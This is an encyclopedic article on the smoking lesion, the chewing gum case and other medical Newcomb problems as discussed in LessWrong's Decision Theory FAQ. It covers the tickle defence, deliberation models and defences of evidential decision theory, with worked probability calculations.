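# The smoking lesion and medical Newcomb problems in LessWrong's Decision Theory FAQ

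## The FAQ's objection: chewing gum, a hidden gene and evidential decision theory

A medical Newcomb problem is a choice in which a hidden condition causes both an act and an illness, so the act is evidence of the illness but does not cause it. In the best-known case, the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Philosophers use such cases against evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that a rational agent chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. In the smoking lesion, learning that she smokes would be bad news because it is evidence that she has the lesion. EDT therefore seems to imply that she should give up a harmless pleasure, even though doing so cannot change whether she has the lesion. Most people who consider the case think that she should smoke.

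The objection appears in section 11.1.3 of the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which Luke Muehlhauser (as lukeprog) and a co-author known as crazy88 published on LessWrong, a community site for essays on rationality. The FAQ introduces normative decision theory, the study of what an ideal agent would choose, and much of it follows two textbooks. Its eleventh section covers problems where the textbook advice to maximise expected utility is ambiguous, starting with Newcomb's problem.

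### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the FAQ's version, a superintelligent machine called Omega sets two boxes before you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed. You may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would one-box. You have watched Omega predict the choices of a thousand earlier players without a mistake. It has already left, and nothing you do now can change what the closed box contains. Nozick tried the problem on many people. Almost all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they were split about evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing.

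Two-boxers appeal to dominance. One act dominates another if it turns out better in every state of the world that the choice cannot influence, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. One-boxers point out that everyone who took both boxes left with $1,000, while everyone who took one left with a million.

The FAQ uses a coat thief to illustrate a well-known problem with dominance reasoning. The thief would prefer to have the coat whether or not he is charged, but that is a poor argument for stealing it, since stealing makes a charge more likely. The states must therefore be independent of the act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute between EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) to the meaning of "independent". EDT requires probabilistic independence, which means that supposing you do the act doesn't change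 the probability of the state. CDT, the view that you should choose the act you expect to have the best effects, requires only that the act have no influence on the state. The contents of the closed box are independent of your choice in CDT's sense but not in EDT's.

Each theory has a formula to match. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the contrast in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976), where they separated an act's value as news, V, from its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals, U. Write D(A & S) for how desirable it is to do act A in state S. EDT tells the agent to maximise

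V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A & S),

which weighs each state by its probability given the act. CDT tells her to maximise

U(A) = Σ P(K) × D(A & K),

where the states K describe everything that her act cannot influence, and their probabilities stay the same whichever act she considers. This way of writing U comes from Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of conditionals instead ("if I were to take one box, it would contain a million"), and the FAQ follows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the two versions give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

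*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) uses a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, one-boxing has a news value of 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing has a news value of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000, or $101,000, so EDT takes one box. In CDT, the probability p that the million is already there is the same for both acts, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

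### From King Solomon to chewing gum

On Newcomb's problem, then, EDT gets the money. Defenders of CDT answered with cases in which EDT's advice looks foolish. Nozick's 1969 paper already contained two of them, unnamed. They are usually called Solomon's problem, after an example in Gibbard and Harper's paper, which circulated in January 1976 and was published in 1978, so later writers give it either date. In the example, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic kings often do this and often lose their thrones to revolts. He also knows that these kings' sneaky and ignoble bearing, not their affairs, causes the revolts. Sending for the woman would be evidence that he lacks charisma, but it would not make him less charismatic.

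The smoking example comes from the tobacco industry. According to Schwarz's textbook, when the link between cigarettes and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, the companies promoted the idea of a common cause, a genetic disposition that produced both the desire to smoke and the disease. Stern calls the imaginary world in which this is true "Big Tobacco's Dream". The companies assumed that people who believed the story would go on smoking, but under EDT, they apparently should stop. Schwarz gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and supposes that the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The expected value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2. An evidential agent would get the same figures if cigarettes really did cause the cancer, and many critics object mainly to this failure to distinguish a cause from a symptom.

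The version that most later writers quote, and the one the FAQ cites, comes from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, a paper that circulated in 2005 and came out in 2007. Egan's agent, Susan, knows that smoking and lung cancer go together only because one condition tends to cause both. She prefers smoking to not smoking if she is going to get cancer, and prefers it if she is not. Egan thinks it clear that she should smoke, and concludes that EDT, which tells her not to, cannot be the correct theory of rational choice. (CDT fares no better in the rest of the paper, where Egan brings other cases against it.)

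The FAQ mentions the smoking lesion and King Solomon's problem but works through neither. It takes its example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replaced cigarettes with chewing gum in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) because smoking does cause lung cancer. Psychologists have found that people often judge a syllogism by whether its conclusion sounds true rather than whether it follows, and Yudkowsky did not want readers to reject smoking because of what they know about real cigarettes. Solomon's problem has a similar fault, since people would expect a real king's adulteries to affect whether he is overthrown. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* goes further and calls the smoking version "needlessly confusing".

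In the gum story, a first study reports that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. Perhaps, the researchers suggest, saliva sliding down the throat wears away its defences against bacteria. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and it breaks the deaths down by gene:

| | Chew gum | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
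| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Both carriers and non-carriers do better if they chew gum. In a test-tube experiment, the saliva produced by chewing gum kills the bacteria that form abscesses, which explains the benefit. The researchers now suppose that carriers evolved a taste for gum because they need the protection. Chewers as a group die more often because so many of them are carriers. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within every subgroup.

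Yudkowsky remarks that a friend would be alarmed to hear you had decided to chew gum, just as she would be to hear you had taken both of Omega's boxes. But the gum protects you whichever gene you have.

### The calculation

The FAQ gives no calculation for this case, and its figures don't quite allow one. The death rate among all chewers must lie between 8%, the rate for chewers without the gene, and 89%, the rate for those with it, yet in the first study it is 90%. For abstainers the limits are 11% and 99%, and the first study has 10%. This inconsistency doesn't affect the argument, but it means that any calculation has to assume the share of carriers in each group.

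Let 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry CGTA, and let the agent care only about survival. If she has no other evidence about her genes, her probability of carrying CGTA is 0.9 given that she chews and 0.1 given that she abstains. EDT then puts her risk of death at

- chewing: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- abstaining: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

and it advises her to leave the gum alone.

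CDT keeps the probability of the gene fixed across the two acts. In Yudkowsky's analysis the causal agent begins with the rate in the general population. If half of all people chew, the assumed figures make that rate 50%, and her risk is

- chewing: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- abstaining: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

so she chews. The causal verdict would survive any other figure for the gene. Gum lowers the risk by 3 percentage points for a woman certain that she lacks CGTA, by 10 points for one certain that she has it, and by something in between for everyone else.

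EDT prefers abstaining even when the correlation between chewing and the gene is weak. It is enough that chewers carry the gene slightly more than 54% of the time and abstainers correspondingly less than 46%. But if the two probabilities were equal for this particular agent, the formulas for V and U would give the same figures, and an evidential agent would also chew. The objection therefore requires that the agent's own choice give her new evidence about her genes, which a correlation in the population does not guarantee.

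### "If you're so smart, why aren't you healthy?"

If it does, the causal theorist can say that dominance applies here without the coat thief's mistake, because chewing gum cannot give anyone a gene. Schwarz's textbook describes a friend in Newcomb's problem who has looked inside the closed box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she had seen, so you can follow her advice without hearing it. A doctor who has read your genetic test and wants you to live would likewise advise chewing gum whatever the result. The evidential agent abstains even though she knows what the doctor would advise. Egan, borrowing a phrase from Lewis, calls this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

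The causal agent can also take account of what her own choice reveals. Suppose that she has settled on chewing, takes this as a sign of CGTA, and raises her probability of having the gene from 0.5 to 0.9. Her expected risk from chewing rises to 80.9%, but at the same probability her risk from abstaining is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11%, or 90.2%, so she still has no reason to abstain. The lower figure of 19.8% applies to a group of people who mostly lack the gene, and abstaining would not change whether she has it.

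In section 11.4, the FAQ uses this to defend two-boxing. One-boxers have long taunted causal theorists with the question "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, the irrational will be rich, and that this shows nothing about who chose well. James Joyce has a character named Rachel make this reply in a 1999 book that the FAQ quotes at length. Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She tells the one-boxer Irene that the million was never available to her, because the predictor had predicted that she would take the $1,000, and that taking it was therefore the best she could do. She admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but she envies the full box Irene had in front of her, and it does not follow that leaving $1,000 behind was sensible.

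For readers who find this reply slippery, the FAQ applies it to the chewing gum case. Abstainers live longer than chewers on average, so an abstainer could ask a chewer, "if you're so smart, why aren't you healthy?" Here the reply is easy to accept. The chewer is sicker because she is more likely to have a bad gene, and the abstainer was lucky in her genes, not wiser in her choice. The FAQ says almost everyone agrees that one should chew, and the causal theorist asks only for the same answer in Newcomb's problem. Muehlhauser had posted a draft of the section as *Decision theory and "winning"*, and crazy88 explained in a comment on it that the section summarises a popular view without endorsing it. On that view, Omega rewards the type of agent you were when it made its prediction, and your decision comes too late to change your type.

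Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, whom the FAQ quotes in defence of one-boxing, argue that if everyone knows one strategy does better on average, it is rational to play it. But abstainers as a group also do better on average than chewers. One-boxers who rely on this principle but would chew the gum have to explain why averages should guide the choice of boxes but not the choice about gum.

In 1969 Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, had asked one-boxers to explain how such cases differ from Newcomb's problem. Even if they could not, he recognised, two-boxers would still have to explain why nearly everyone finds one case clear but people disagree about the other. Until someone explains that, a verdict on chewing gum does not settle how many boxes to take. Yudkowsky tries to explain the difference. He grants that a chewer with CGTA may wish she had different genes without wishing she decided differently,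 so her poor health does not count against her reasoning. He denies that two-boxers can say the same of their poverty. Under his timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chews the gum and takes one box.

Evidential theorists can reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who already knows her desires learns nothing more about her genes by acting on them, and so chews. Muehlhauser and crazy88 do not think this rescues EDT, and they close section 11.1.3 with a dilemma. If the tickle defence fails, the evidential agent abstains from gum and loses on medical Newcomb problems. If it succeeds, the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem, where she loses just as a CDT agent does. The second case is a problem for people who adopted EDT because it gets the million, but not for convinced two-boxers, who do not consider taking both boxes a loss.

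## The tickle defence: an agent who knows her desires will chew

The calculation that led the evidential agent to avoid gum assumed that her choice was her only evidence about her genes. The philosopher Ellery Eells denied that a rational agent would be in that position. If a gene makes people chew gum, it presumably does so by making them want gum, and a woman who wants gum can usually tell. Her desire is then already evidence that she has the gene, and chewing adds no further evidence. The name "tickle defence" comes from a thought experiment in which you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the million is in Newcomb's closed box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box.

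Eells developed the argument over three publications. The FAQ credits it to the earliest, the article *Causality, Utility, and Decision* (1981). The book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) states the assumption the argument depends on. *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984), which Yudkowsky cites for the whole defence, adds a model of how deliberation changes what an agent knows about herself.

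### Screening off

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the assumption from Eells's 1982 book. Eells supposes that a common cause leads a rational person to an act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the best one available, and that she believes the cause works this way. This rules out a gene that makes her chew gum regardless of what she wants, as well as one that changes how she reasons. Khan (2023) reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Eells held the agent will think any influence the gene has on her reasoning is negligible compared with her training and whatever else made her rational.

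Khan sets out the next steps in probabilities, using a smoking gene. For the gum, write G for the gene, C for chewing and D for the desire that the agent has noticed. Once we know that she has the desire, the gene makes no further difference to what she does:

P(C | D & G) = P(C | D & not-G).

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so what she does makes no further difference to the probability of the gene:

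P(G | D & C) = P(G | D & not-C) = P(G | D).

The desire, D, screens off the act from the gene. She already knows D when she chooses, so the evidential formula should use probabilities conditional on D.

Suppose that 90% of people who want gum carry CGTA, and 10% of people who don't. A woman who notices the desire puts her probability of having the gene at 0.9 whether she chews or not, and a woman who notices no desire puts it at 0.1. The second gum study's death rates then give these risks:

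| | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She notices a desire for gum | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| She notices no desire | 16.1% | 19.8% |

Both women chew, one because she likes gum and needs it, the other as a mild medicine. The comparison that put the evidential agent off chewing before, 80.9% against 19.8%, runs diagonally across this table. It compares a chewer who wants gum with an abstainer who doesn't, and no agent who knows her desires has that choice.

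The tickle defence doesn't require the agent to find out whether she has the gene, though in Yudkowsky's summary her desire settles that question. Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave EDT its standard form, works through a case in which she does find out in *Chapter 4: Decision*. It starts from the genetic hypothesis behind the smoking example, which the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. In Jeffrey's example, people with the bad variant of the gene smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. If a smoker thinks she has a 30% chance of having the bad variant, her probability of cancer is 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits, and quitting is more desirable by 1.8 units. If she became certain of her genes, continuing would be more desirable,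 by 4.2 units with the bad variant and 4.96 with the good one.

Jeffrey doubts that the smoker faces a decision problem at all, and he does not conclude that she should smoke. A real smoker is unsure which genes she has, and on Fisher's hypothesis those genes have already fixed the odds that she will continue, at either 9 to 1 or even. He thinks she is less making up her mind than discovering how it is already made up. Eells's argument does not require certainty about the gene. The woman who wants gum is unsure whether she has CGTA, but she chews anyway because her choice doesn't change how likely she thinks it is that she has it.

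The evidential formula can still favour chewing when her knowledge of her desire doesn't completely screen off her choice from the gene. Suppose that after she has noticed her desire, chewing would still raise the probability of the gene to 0.95 and abstaining would lower it to 0.85. Her risk is 85.0% if she chews and 85.8% if she abstains, so she chews. Near these probabilities, her choice would have to shift the probability of the gene by about 11 percentage points before the formula favoured abstaining.

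### Desires the agent cannot see

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, examines two ways the argument could break down. The first is that the gene might bypass desire. Bas van Fraassen once suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke ends in smoking. Smoking would then be evidence of the gene even for someone who knew exactly what she wanted. Arif Ahmed replies, in a 2014 book on EDT, that such an agent really chooses whether to *try* to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz agrees, and the reply seems right.

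Hidden desires are harder to deal with. Ahmed suggests that someone ignorant of her own beliefs and desires could not apply decision theory in the first place. Schwarz calls this confused. The theory requires that she choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do that without knowing what they are. Nor are hidden desires far-fetched, since many psychological theories are full of them. (Yudkowsky's ice-cream case, Newcomb's soda, simply stipulates a desire that the agent cannot detect.)

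David Lewis had made a related complaint in 1981. He granted that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents too, including those who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that CDT is also demanding, since its users must weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison considers each theory at its best. Huttegger's argument is stronger for the FAQ's purposes, because the FAQ is about what an ideal agent would choose. Lewis's point still matters to anyone who wants to follow EDT with ordinary, incomplete self-knowledge.

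Self-knowledge doesn't help in one kind of case. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an honest, all-knowing predictor who tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she lacks it and won't. However well she knows her desires, smoking now implies that she has the lesion and abstaining implies that she doesn't, so EDT recommends abstaining. The gum studies show only that most chewers have the gene, without any such announcement, so a desire could account for the whole correlation.

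Eells also argued that an agent who cannot read her desires directly can instead observe what she is inclined to do. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes the procedure. The agent calculates, becomes inclined towards an act, treats that inclination as evidence, and recalculates until her beliefs and inclinations stop changing. The "metatickle" is what she learns about her own beliefs and desires along the way.

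A woman who cannot tell whether she wants gum first calculates that abstaining is safer, with a risk of 19.8% against 80.9% for chewing, and she starts to lean towards abstaining. If people who lean that way mostly lack the CGTA gene, she should now put her probability of having it at about 0.1, whatever she goes on to do. But at 0.1 chewing is safer, with a risk of 16.1% against 19.8%. She therefore starts to lean towards chewing, takes this as a sign of the gene and raises the probability to 0.9. Chewing is still safer at 0.9, so she has no reason to change her mind again.

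Yudkowsky objects that this procedure makes agents assign probabilities to their own decisions, sometimes revise them sharply, and repeat the process with no guarantee that it ends. It ends in the gum case because chewing is better at every fixed probability of the gene. But my example made this easy by assuming that once the agent knows which way she leans, her act gives no further evidence about the gene.

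Schwarz doubts that an inclination can do this. While the agent is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, smoking is no longer news, but by then she has already decided. The formula also leaves the value of abstaining undefined at that point, because it would have to condition on an event with probability zero.

Jeffrey tried to avoid the sequence of revisions by asking whether the agent would still prefer each option if she supposed she had finally decided on it. With the same figures, a woman who supposes she has decided to abstain would rather chew, and one who supposes she has decided to chew still prefers chewing, so only chewing passes. By 1983 Jeffrey had given up this test as a general solution because of another of van Fraassen's cases. Whatever might stop a person from carrying out her decision could be evidence about the state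 of the world, and then knowing the decision does not screen off the act from that state.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

In 1982, Brian Skyrms turned the worry about half-made decisions into a mathematical objection. In the model, as Huttegger presents it, the agent becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. Her choice gradually stops being evidence about the state of the world, but only as she becomes certain of what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who begins undecided becomes more likely to take one box. As she nears certainty, the correlation weakens until the two acts have equal value and her probabilities stop changing. She is then almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

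The same thing can happen in the gum case. Suppose a woman is nearly certain that she will abstain, and her probability of having the gene is 10% if she abstains and about 14.6% if she chews. Both acts then carry a risk of 19.8%, and her deliberation stalls before she reaches the causal answer. Eells replied in the 1984 paper that agents feel some urgency to act and so avoid staying undecided. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, so adding it amounts to a new decision theory. Huttegger also objects that it is unclear why urgency should favour taking two boxes over one.

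Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for how inclinations change but drops the link between self-knowledge and certainty about the act. The probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing are now separate quantities that converge as the agent deliberates and stay equal once they meet. She may still lean towards one-boxing at first. But when the two acts reach equal value, she keeps examining her attitudes, because the remaining correlation means she may have more to learn. As the correlation shrinks further, two-boxing becomes the more valuable act, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

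Khan's analysis shows why the details of the path don't matter here. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only while the two probabilities of the million differ by more than $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. Any process that makes the probabilities equal must first bring the difference below that threshold. Similarly, in the gum case, the two risks still differ when the gene is equally probable given either act, so an agent whose choice has stopped being evidence always chews. Khan finds that the model does not reconcile the theories in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must guess which city Death has predicted she will be in. Neither of her options is better in both states, and under a natural version of the model her starting beliefs determine where she ends up.

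The model depends on the strong assumption that deliberation eventually uncovers everything she could learn from her act. Huttegger accepts that it may not. A predictor might know more about how she decides than she can discover by thinking, in which case her choice stays correlated with the prediction and she may take one box. Huttegger describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", because she believes that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses influences her choice. The description is fair, but an agent can still be in this position, as is someone who suspects that a gene affects her choices in ways she cannot trace.

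### The FAQ's two rebuttals

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reject the tickle defence on other grounds. They first cite a 1994 book by Jordan Howard Sobel for the result that the defence does not make EDT and CDT agree in every case. Sobel's 1986 paper contains an example. You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You are also nearly sure that the screen flashes the word POPCORN, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that you will go to the lobby only if the signal makes you. Sobel ranks the outcomes like this:

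| | Popcorn left | None left |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good | very bad |
| Stay | bad | so-so |

Under CDT, you should stay, since there is almost certainly no popcorn. But going would be a near-certain sign that there is some, so under EDT you should go. In Eells's procedure, you lean towards going, take this as evidence of the signal, and become more confident that there is popcorn. You end up nearly sure of it whether you go or stay, so the popcorn is now independent of your choice, as Eells wanted, and going still looks best. A causal agent with those final beliefs would go too. The problem is that you came to hold them because you wanted popcorn.

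This is a good objection to the claim that EDT can always imitate CDT, but it doesn't undermine the defence in the gum case. Staying in your seat is right only because popcorn is improbable, so a change in that probability can reverse the answer. Chewing gum is right whatever the probability of CGTA, so it doesn't matter what probability the agent assigns after deliberating. Sobel grants that once acts and states are independent, Eells's conclusion follows wherever the rational act is dominant. The FAQ therefore dismisses the defence because it fails in a different case, even though it works in the FAQ's own example if the agent knows her desires.

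The other rebuttal is that a successful defence can also lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If whatever the predictor detected in you works through your beliefs and desires, and you know these, you learn nothing more about the closed box from your choice. Eells was happy with this result. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists of the time thought two-boxing was rational, so the result counted in the defence's favour.

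The tickle defence can succeed with the gum and fail with the boxes, depending on what the agent knows in each case, so people who favour EDT because it gets the million have more options than the FAQ's dilemma suggests. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that nothing a participant knows, including a first inclination towards one box, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. That condition excludes any useful tickle, so an evidential agent takes one box, though Neal thinks she is wrong to, at least when the predictor is fallible. Nobody has attached such a condition to the gum. The stakes also make the defence easier to sustain for the gum. A leftover correlation of one percentage point is enough to make the agent in Newcomb's problem leave the $1,000 behind, while the woman who wants gum will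 still chew if the leftover correlation is as high as about eleven points.

So an evidential agent could chew and still take one box. But this combination does not hold in general, since she would take both boxes if the transparent one held enough money, and she would not chew if the benefit from gum were small enough. Eells would also deny that a rational agent can know as little about herself as Neal's condition requires.

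### Whose statistics?

Some LessWrong contributors think the case against EDT fails even without considering the agent's desires. The studies describe chewers in general, most of whom chew because they feel like it. An agent who chews because she calculated that she should is not a random member of that group, so its death rate may not apply to her. In a world containing only evidential agents who don't know whether they have the smoking lesion, if EDT led them all to abstain, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion to justify abstaining. The smokers in the original statistics must have reasoned differently or known something more.

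Ahmed reaches a similar conclusion by considering the agent's reasons. Suppose she knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. If she then abstains, she learns only that she follows EDT, which has no bearing on her genes, so smoking was not worse news after all.

These arguments rightly place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the correlation extends to the deliberating agent, but they don't establish which statistics she should use instead. One LessWrong critic gives the example of HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs, who die more often than untreated patients because doctors give the drugs to the sickest. A doctor who cannot see how sick each patient was needs a way to separate the effect of the drugs from the reasons for prescribing them, and advice to find a better comparison group does not provide one. The critic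 adds that anyone who uses such a method is no longer following EDT. Defenders reply that a true evidential agent conditions on everything she knows, including how the statistics were produced, though one of them admits that it is very unclear how to do this in practice.

Schwarz also offers a case in which the correlation persists among evidential agents. In "Smoking Lesion 2", the gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and be healthy. Carriers therefore smoke, as EDT recommends. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but does not know it, and she cannot tell how strong her desire is. If she abstains, she can be confident that she is healthy, so EDT recommends that she give up a harmless pleasure. Ahmed's argument does not apply to her, because she does not know whether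 smoking is worse news given her own desires. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, and it does require that she cannot distinguish a mild liking for cigarettes from a craving that outweighs cancer.

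## Abstaining as the right choice: defences of the evidential advice

The tickle defence doesn't cover every case. In Schwarz's "Smoking Lesion 2", for example, EDT still tells the agent to abstain. Some writers think this is good advice, for the same reason that she should take one box in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Smoking Lesion* accepts that you shouldn't smoke in the scenario the post describes, and adds that not smoking will improve your chances of avoiding cancer. The commenter answers the objection that abstaining cannot affect your chances of cancer by saying that, in that sense, two-boxing cannot affect your chances of getting the million either.

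A 2013 LessWrong essay, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, defends this view by arguing that you should choose the act that fits the history you would like to be in. If earlier events determine what you will do, each act fits some pasts and rules out others. You cannot change the past by acting, but in a deterministic world you cannot change the future either, and that is no reason to stop working for a good one. In the essay's "A,B-Game", a perfect predictor states that everyone who presses button A has a gene that gives them a life expectancy of 100 years, while everyone who presses button B has one that leads to death from cancer at an average age of 40. The essay favours pressing A, even if that means paying a lot.

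A commenter objected that the predictor's statement could be true in only three ways. The predictor might admit only players whose decisions already match their genes, interfere with players' answers, or alter their genes to match. Deciding on A gets someone a better gene only in the third case, where the decision causes the change. In the first case, a player who decides on A merely learns that she has the good gene, and a woman with the bad gene who would have decided on A never gets to play.

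In *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), Johannes Treutlein uses a term from a 2010 paper by Paul Almond to explain when abstaining makes sense. An agent has "evidential power" over her condition as long as she could still learn something about it from her choice. A woman who doesn't know whether she wants gum has this power, but she loses it once she notices the desire. Treutlein thinks she should use this power while she has it, by abstaining.

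### The two-boxing gene

Many people who take one box would still chew the gum, and two thought experiments are meant to make that combination uncomfortable. Caspar Oesterheld presents the first in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (2015). In it, a study shows that most two-boxers carry a certain gene and that one-boxers don't. Omega offers you the usual boxes and has put $1 million in the closed one if you lack the gene. It has looked only at your DNA and has not simulated your reasoning.

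Oesterheld expected most LessWrong readers to take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with a two-boxing gene. Yet the extra $1,000 corresponds to the gum's protection, the two-boxing gene to CGTA, and the empty box to the abscess. Oesterheld suspected that readers imagine an urge to chew that isn't in the gum story, which would make the choice itself uninformative. It is less clear how a gene would affect people's choice of boxes. It might make some decision theories more appealing, in which case an agent could not rule it out by examining her desires.

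Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory (UDT), replied that the answer depends on how Omega picked the gene. If Omega searched for the gene most common among two-boxers, people who reason as you do can affect the search by all taking one box, which keeps their own genes from being the ones that leave a box empty. But if Omega picked a gene at random and it happened to correlate with two-boxing, the same number of boxes are full whatever those people do, and they may as well take the extra $1,000. Wei Dai compared CGTA to the random gene, because nobody searched for a gene common among gum-chewers in order to give its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld answered that the body always reads CGTA, just as Omega always reads the two-boxing gene.

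That is true of the mechanism, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's point. Nobody's decision about gum affects which gene causes abscesses. A person can consistently chew gum and take one box if she takes one box because Omega's search might have depended on decisions like hers.

### The Coin Flip Creation problem

Treutlein's problem specifies where the correlation comes from. Omega offers you the two boxes and tells you that it tossed a coin before creating you. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1 million in the closed box and made you someone who would take only that box in this exact problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the closed box empty and made you someone who would take both. You don't know how Omega did this, but it may have given you a decision theory or added a single fixed rule to an ordinary brain.

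Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1 million and two-boxing $1,000. CDT leaves the coin at even odds, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Treutlein expects people to feel that one-boxing wins. Anyone who does has accepted the evidential answer in a problem built like the smoking lesion, because a coin doesn't predict or simulate anybody. In a second version, Omega also simulates your decision after creating you and fills the box accordingly. The odds and payoffs are the same, and Treutlein finds it strange that some theories would then switch from two-boxing to one-boxing.

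Many people respond that they would have no choice in the problem. Treutlein answers that physics determines everyone's choices, including those in the original Newcomb's problem, and that people have to deliberate anyway. That reply is sound, and even two-boxers can accept it. Neal, for one, requires that participants be free to reconsider, but only in an ordinary sense compatible with determinism.

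A commenter raised a harder objection. Suppose Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives one child from each group to each of three gurus, who teach CDT, EDT and a timeless theory. Both of the EDT guru's pupils try to take one box, but one of them mysteriously takes both and gets $1,000. Both of the CDT guru's pupils try to take two boxes, but one of them mysteriously takes one and gets the million. Every guru has one rich pupil and one poor one, so the million can't be credited to EDT. Treutlein replied that Omega could have arranged for the tails children to find EDT unconvincing, so that they would never feel a conflict between their intentions and their actions. This makes the story coherent, but the gurus still cannot make any pupil richer.

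Treutlein's discussion of parallel worlds supports the same conclusion. If a quantum coin produces equal numbers of heads and tails worlds, an agent who cares equally about all the people Omega creates should be indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing, because half of them will find the million whatever they choose. Treutlein thinks an egoist still has reason to one-box, because doing so reveals that she is in a heads world. In Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, by contrast, everyone could become a millionaire by taking one box. The gum case is like the coin flip, because inheritance has already determined how many people carry CGTA.

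### Newcomb's soda

Muehlhauser and crazy88 follow the chewing gum case with another from Yudkowsky, in which the agent cannot feel the relevant desire. You take part in a double-blind trial of two sodas, which an algorithm assigns at random to equal numbers of people. The "chocolate soda" produces a strong subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" produces one for vanilla. After drinking your soda, you choose one ice cream to eat. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

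If those figures apply to you, chocolate has an evidential value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and vanilla has an evidential value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. CDT instead uses the algorithm's even odds of assigning either soda.

| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends EDT's choice of chocolate, which the FAQ counts as a loss. It calculates that EDT favours chocolate whenever the correlation exceeds 50.05%. It then imagines playing a million times with a correlation of 99.9999%, and says that someone who always ate chocolate would collect almost $1 trillion, and someone who always ate vanilla about $1 billion.

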